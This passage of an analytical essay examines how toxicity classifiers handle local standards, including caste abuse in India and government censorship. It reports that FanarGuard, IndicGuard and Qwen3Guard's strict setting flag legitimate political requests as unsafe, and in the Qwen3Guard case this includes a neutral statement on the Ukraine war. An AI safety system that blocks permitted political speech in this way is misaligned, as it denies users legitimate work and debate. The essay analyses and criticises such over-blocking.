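The same approaches give different results when the local majority tolerates abuse. Suppose someone tells a Dalit man that people with his surname should be cleaning sewers, and only Dalits object. Dalits make up roughly a sixth of India's population, so a random panel of five Indians would have a Dalit majority, and label the remark harmful, less than 4% of the time.

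A regional model trained on those labels would miss the abuse. The local standard flags too little here but flagged too much in the previous case, so changing the threshold would help one minority and harm the other.

Asking the targeted group works much better here, because the target is obvious. The equal panels in *ModelCitizens* would also help, because with three Dalits among six raters, the other three could not outvote them. But developers would have to recruit Dalits deliberately, since Bhatt and colleagues got unreliable results on caste even from annotators in different regions of India.

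Human rights protect the Dalit man less than they protect the gay writer. The declaration forbids discrimination by "social origin" and "birth", which fit caste well. But the covenant's duty to ban incitement covers national, racial and religious hatred, without mentioning caste, and a sneer about sewers might not amount to incitement anyway. A site can protect the gay writer by leaving his post up, but to protect the Dalit man it has to remove somebody else's post, which is harder to justify given the right to free expression. A minimum standard based on human rights may therefore leave the remark to the local standard, which tolerates it.

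A written policy could cover the remark with one sentence banning contempt based on caste, including hints about surnames or occupations. A site owner who shares the majority's view has no reason to write that sentence, but campaigners could see that it was missing and ask for it, whereas a gap in a trained model's labels may go unnoticed for years.

### Local standards and censorship

Governments can also invoke local values to suppress criticism. FanarGuard's list of sensitive topics includes secularism, blasphemy laws, Islamic government and the role of religious leaders. Fatehkia and colleagues chose topics on which Arab and Western answers tend to differ, and a respectful answer on any of them can score well. But a government could use much the same filter with a stricter threshold to keep arguments for a secular state out of AI assistants, and justify this as cultural sensitivity.

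Political judgements can enter a model without anyone planning it. The Marathi examples in *IndicGuard* include a request, labelled "identity hate", for help with an essay supporting British rule in India. Many Indians would find that essay repugnant, but a history teacher might set it as an exercise in argument. *IndicGuard* warns that safety systems can suppress legitimate political debate, satire and minority voices, and says that nobody should use its own system without human supervision.

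One country's political sensitivities can also spread to another through a shared language. In the Taiwanese test, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 21 harmless requests as unsafe on its strict setting, 18 of them about politics. One asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. The test does not show that the Chinese government influenced these decisions, and the strict setting deliberately counts controversial text as unsafe. But a Taiwanese site that installed the model would apply a stricter standard for political speech than Chu and colleagues' annotators thought appropriate in Taiwan.

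How easily a government can interfere with a toxicity model depends partly on how the model gets its standard. To make a regional model suppress criticism of the army, officials would need new labels and another round of training. If the model followed a written policy instead, they could order the platform to add a sentence. But if platforms had to publish their policies, journalists could find that sentence and test what it blocked. A change hidden in thousands of training labels would be much harder to detect.
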